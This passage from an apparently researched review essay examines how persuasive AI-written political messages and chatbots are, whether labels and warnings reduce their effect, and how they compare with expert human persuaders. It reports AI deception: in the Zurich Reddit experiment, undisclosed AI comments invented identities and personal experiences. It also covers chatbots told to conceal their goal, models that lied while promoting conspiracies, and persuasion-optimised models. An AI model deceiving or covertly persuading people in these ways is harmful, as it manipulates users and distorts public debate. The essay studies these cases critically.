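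Researchers also disagree about which traits to use for tailoring. Teeny and Matz argued in a letter that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts instead of richer psychological traits, and had tailored the messages too weakly. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted that the tailoring may have been weak. But they answered that age, race and party strongly shape political views, and that campaigns have such data but seldom know a voter's personality. Their reply is persuasive for present campaigns, but it does not settle whether psychological tailoring would work better on policy views. The experiments by Matz and colleagues did not measure those views before and after reading.

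The live format does not obviously explain the difference. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversations that used personal details, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a much larger 2025 study of conversations, found that personalization had only a small effect. For political arguments, tailoring to ordinary demographic facts probably adds little to a good generic message.

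### Telling readers that an AI wrote the message

Few of the Stanford readers recognised AI text, and none saw a label. Karinshak and colleagues tested labels in their second survey, using the vaccination messages by GPT-3 and the CDC. Each of 1,496 participants read one message, which the researchers attributed at random to the CDC, a doctor, an AI or nobody, regardless of who had written it. The table shows the average ratings of argument strength, out of 5.

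| Real author | No label | "CDC" | "Doctor" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.93 | 3.81 | 3.79 | 3.60 |
| CDC | 3.60 | 3.82 | 3.70 | 3.63 |

Readers rated GPT-3's messages a third of a point lower when they were labelled "AI", although these messages otherwise got better ratings than human-written ones. Karinshak and colleagues attribute this to low trust, because participants trusted AI much less than doctors or the CDC. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, since the same label did not lower the ratings of the CDC's messages. The labels had no clear effect on readers' attitudes to vaccination.

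*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a similar result from an experiment by Teigen and colleagues. People judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written than when the same arguments were labelled as human-written.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured attitude change instead. In 2024, they showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages on four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it.

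Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this increase by 0.11 points compared with no label [-1.73, 1.96]. Compared with the human label, it lowered the increase by 1.04 points, which was not significant [-2.89, 0.80]. The AI label may therefore have slightly reduced the effect, but it is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of it compared with no label.

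These findings are compatible with those of Karinshak and colleagues, since a label can make a text seem worse without making its argument less persuasive. But the word "expert" may have made the AI label more reassuring than a plain AI label would have been. Older readers' views also shifted about 3 points less when the label named an AI instead of a human expert. The messages were factual arguments, which readers can judge without knowing the author, so a label might matter more for a personal story.

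Labelling seems to matter more for pictures than for text. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A likely reason is that people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, but not once they know a machine made it.

Matz and colleagues also report that disclosure made no difference. Their 471 participants chose between two iPhone advertisements, both written by GPT-3, and the disclosure applied equally to both. Any general dislike of AI writing would have cancelled out, so the test can't settle whether disclosure matters.

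### Disclosing the purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, distinguished between disclosing that a speaker is an AI and disclosing that it is trying to persuade. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. The third group saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

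Support rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the full disclosure, which added the chatbot's purpose and instructions to the label. After statistical adjustment, the AI label made a difference of only 0.06 points, with a 90% interval of [-1.97, 2.08]. This counts as equivalence because the interval lies well within the limits of ±3.7 points that the researchers had set beforehand. Adding the purpose and instructions to the label reduced persuasion by 6.83 points [4.40, 9.26].

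The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. Participants who saw the full disclosure did learn something new, and afterwards they argued back more and found the chatbot more manipulative. The experiment can't show which part of the card mattered most, but learning that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal may have put people off more than learning that it had a goal.

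A general warning may work too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short lesson before they talked with a chatbot. They were taught that LLMs make mistakes, that people can prompt LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that LLMs may present only one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political topics with Grok 4.5. Some of those who saw the warning in the second experiment were also told which side the chatbot would take.

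Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% [36.8%, 59.5%]. Naming the chatbot's side made no significant difference beyond the general warning. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

The figure of one half depends on how one averages the results. The pooled reduction was 2.06 points [0.73, 3.40], while attitudes in the control groups shifted by an average of 8.42 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently. The warning clearly helped people resist, but the narrow interval around "roughly half" understates the uncertainty.

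### What labelling rules can achieve

Bai and colleagues listed labelling rules as one possible response to AI persuasion. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, the European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, and two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have imposed similar requirements but did not pass. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI.

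Labelling rules may be worth having because people want to know what they are reading, or because labels reduce belief in fake images. But the evidence gives little reason to expect labels to make written policy arguments or chatbots much less persuasive. To reduce their persuasiveness, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to state that it is political and name its sponsor, but do not cover chatbots.

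A rule requiring campaigns to disclose their purpose would depend on their honesty, and covert propagandists would ignore it. A school or platform could instead give a general warning without the persuader's cooperation. Such a warning might also make people resist accurate and useful arguments, but neither experiment tested this. Both experiments used live chatbots. Disclosing the purpose of a one-sided written message, like those in the Stanford surveys, might have less effect because that purpose is already fairly obvious.

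## Persuasion in conversation and outside surveys

In a conversation, an AI can answer each objection a person raises, while the writer of a fixed message has to guess what readers will object to. In the Stanford experiments, the views of people who read a single message shifted by about 2 to 4 points. The views of people who talked with newer models have often shifted by about 10 points, although they discussed different issues and had agreed to spend several minutes talking.

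### Conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop had not shrunk two months later. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs meet emotional needs and therefore resist evidence.

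A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which ones reduced belief. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the chatbot used facts and by 3.8 points when it argued without them.

This does not mean that the truth has an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued either for or against it. The models were allowed to lie, and they could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants whose chatbot promoted the theory found it more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose chatbot debunked it.

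Debunking conspiracies produced more of the very large changes in belief than promoting them did, and a later correction undid the effect of the false arguments. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Whether a chatbot informs or misleads people depends heavily on its developers and on whoever writes its instructions.

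### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 LLMs. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than reading a single message by the same model, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points (52%). A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

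Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain in persuasion from conversation over single messages, although their experiments could have detected a gain of 3 points. Their chatbots may have added little information to the arguments in the single messages.

In the British experiments, using ten times as much computing power for initial training added 1.59 points [1.07, 2.13] to a chatbot's persuasive effect. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from large amounts of text, could have a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.50 points apart.

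For their own post-training, the researchers built a separate reward model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift the person's view most. This added 2.32 points for open models and made a small one with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points. Giving models personal information about the participant added 0.43 points.

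Persuasion also depended on the instructions given to the models. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Some techniques from psychology and campaigning, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But Yale researchers who compared frontier models in March 2026 found that instructions to provide a lot of information made only some models more persuasive.

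Accuracy often fell when persuasion improved. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product, since one model that the researchers told to make things up made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people significantly more. David Rand, who worked on the study, suggests in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

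*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested chatbots during election campaigns. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, a six-minute conversation moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Harris, and Harris supporters just over 2 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes the shift towards Harris as roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement.

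Americans already knew a lot about both candidates, which may explain the smaller effects there. Opinions shifted by 10 to 14 points on a less familiar question, whether to legalize psychedelics. Facts again seem to have been important. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that chatbots lost more than half their effect when they could not use facts, and that about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

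### AI against trained persuaders

AI and ordinary people were about equally persuasive in single messages, but this no longer holds for frontier models in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants discussed one of ten British policies by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with either a frontier model or a person. The skilled human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They also helped choose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them.

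The table shows how far each group moved people, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved them. Both figures are in points out of 100.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 [6.7, 9.7] |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 [4.1, 7.1] |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 [4.3, 7.5] |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 [3.1, 6.1] |
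| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 [2.5, 5.7] |

The AI's persuasive effect was nearly three times that of lay people. As coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then made about 50% more checkable claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

Before coaching, the debaters averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points [-1.7, 1.6]. This is better evidence of a tie than the Stanford comparisons provide, because the interval excludes a lead even half as large as the unrestricted AI's.

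The restriction also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Once the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer differed significantly. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver, with little sign of special rhetorical skill. The evidence is not conclusive, because participants also found the restricted AI more human and less enjoyable to talk to, and the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random.

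If this explanation is right, it may also help explain the earlier near-ties, because a 200-word message has room for only a few claims, whether a person or a model writes it.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

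The researchers also measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21p more after talking with AI and about 7p more after talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 [0.4, 3.3], and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, people who had talked with AI no longer gave significantly more than those who had talked with canvassers.

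### The unauthorized experiment on Reddit

People in these experiments had signed up for a study and were paid for their attention. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to study persuasion without those conditions. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

According to Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the team used 34 accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 to post more than 1,500 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. For some of these, a model first inferred the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. Models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, and an LLM judge picked the one to publish.

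Nobody on the forum had consented, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The team told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Moderators and users objected to the deception, the invented identities and the profiling. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the university formally warned the principal investigator. The team decided not to publish the full study.

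The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that the AI comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human ones. This figure deserves little weight. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, so they were comparing carefully selected AI replies with whatever ordinary users wrote. A delta, which users award publicly to a comment that changed their view, may also reflect politeness or one conceded point.

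The AI-written comments also included false personal details. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments, which moderators had released, and found that 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or a background of trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which an LLM does not have. Human commenters might also have earned more deltas if they had invented suitable life stories. The analysis cannot show which tactics worked, partly because the released data do not include the model or experimental condition for each comment.

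### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a stronger test of covert persuasion. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. People in the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

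Eight weeks of covert argument shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If answers on a 101-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the covert argument would shift them by less than 1 point and the open conversation by 9, about as much as the conversations in the survey experiments did.

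The result does not show that people resist hidden persuasion better than open persuasion, because the covert chatbot had to wait for an opening, while everyone in the third group was supposed to hear the case against their view. Many of the covert chatbot's users may rarely have mentioned economic policy. The experiment therefore measured exposure as well as persuasion, which makes it a better guide to ordinary use. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into a political argument. A chatbot that kept raising politics unprompted might have more effect, but users would also be more likely to notice or to stop using it.

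### The dispute over practical importance

Bai and Willer think their results are a reason to consider regulation. Willer told Walsh that foreign or domestic actors might use artificial agents to flood social media during the 2026 US midterm elections. The later experiments strengthen the case for concern in some ways. Their effects were larger, and some lasted for months. They also showed that a small open model can become highly persuasive outside any AI company's control. None of this establishes that a campaign could have the same effects on people who had not agreed to listen.

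Others are more concerned that AI makes persuasion cheap to produce. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues found that a Russian-linked site published far more after it adopted GPT-3. AI has also made live conversation cheaper. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes midterm campaigns whose chatbots could hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, was one of the candidates using them, even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

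But campaigns also have to pay to reach voters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that includes this cost and puts the price of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 by traditional methods. A saving of about a quarter to a half would matter to a campaign with a fixed budget, but it is far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing a message.

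Simon argues that attention is the main obstacle, because getting people to listen is harder than persuading those who are already listening. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the midterms and found little. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

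At such a reply rate, a campaign that texted a million people would get about 17,000 replies. Even if each person who replied moved by 12.9 points, which was AI's immediate effect in the contest with human persuaders, average support among the million would rise by only about 0.2 points. A campaign could still find this worthwhile if the texts were cheap enough and the race close enough.

Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, and that Democrats nevertheless beat their polls by about four points in key races. But many things affect election results and polling errors, and seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking with an AI. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point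 scale of how far such campaigns spread. The report dates from 2024, before most of the models that did best in conversation existed.

The argument about attention applies least to the companies that run popular chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with these systems every week, sometimes about politics, so the companies don't have to persuade them to start. Kalla's experiment suggests that slipping arguments into everyday chats would change few minds on an issue that users seldom raise. It does not show what would happen if users asked a biased chatbot directly about the issue or about how to vote.
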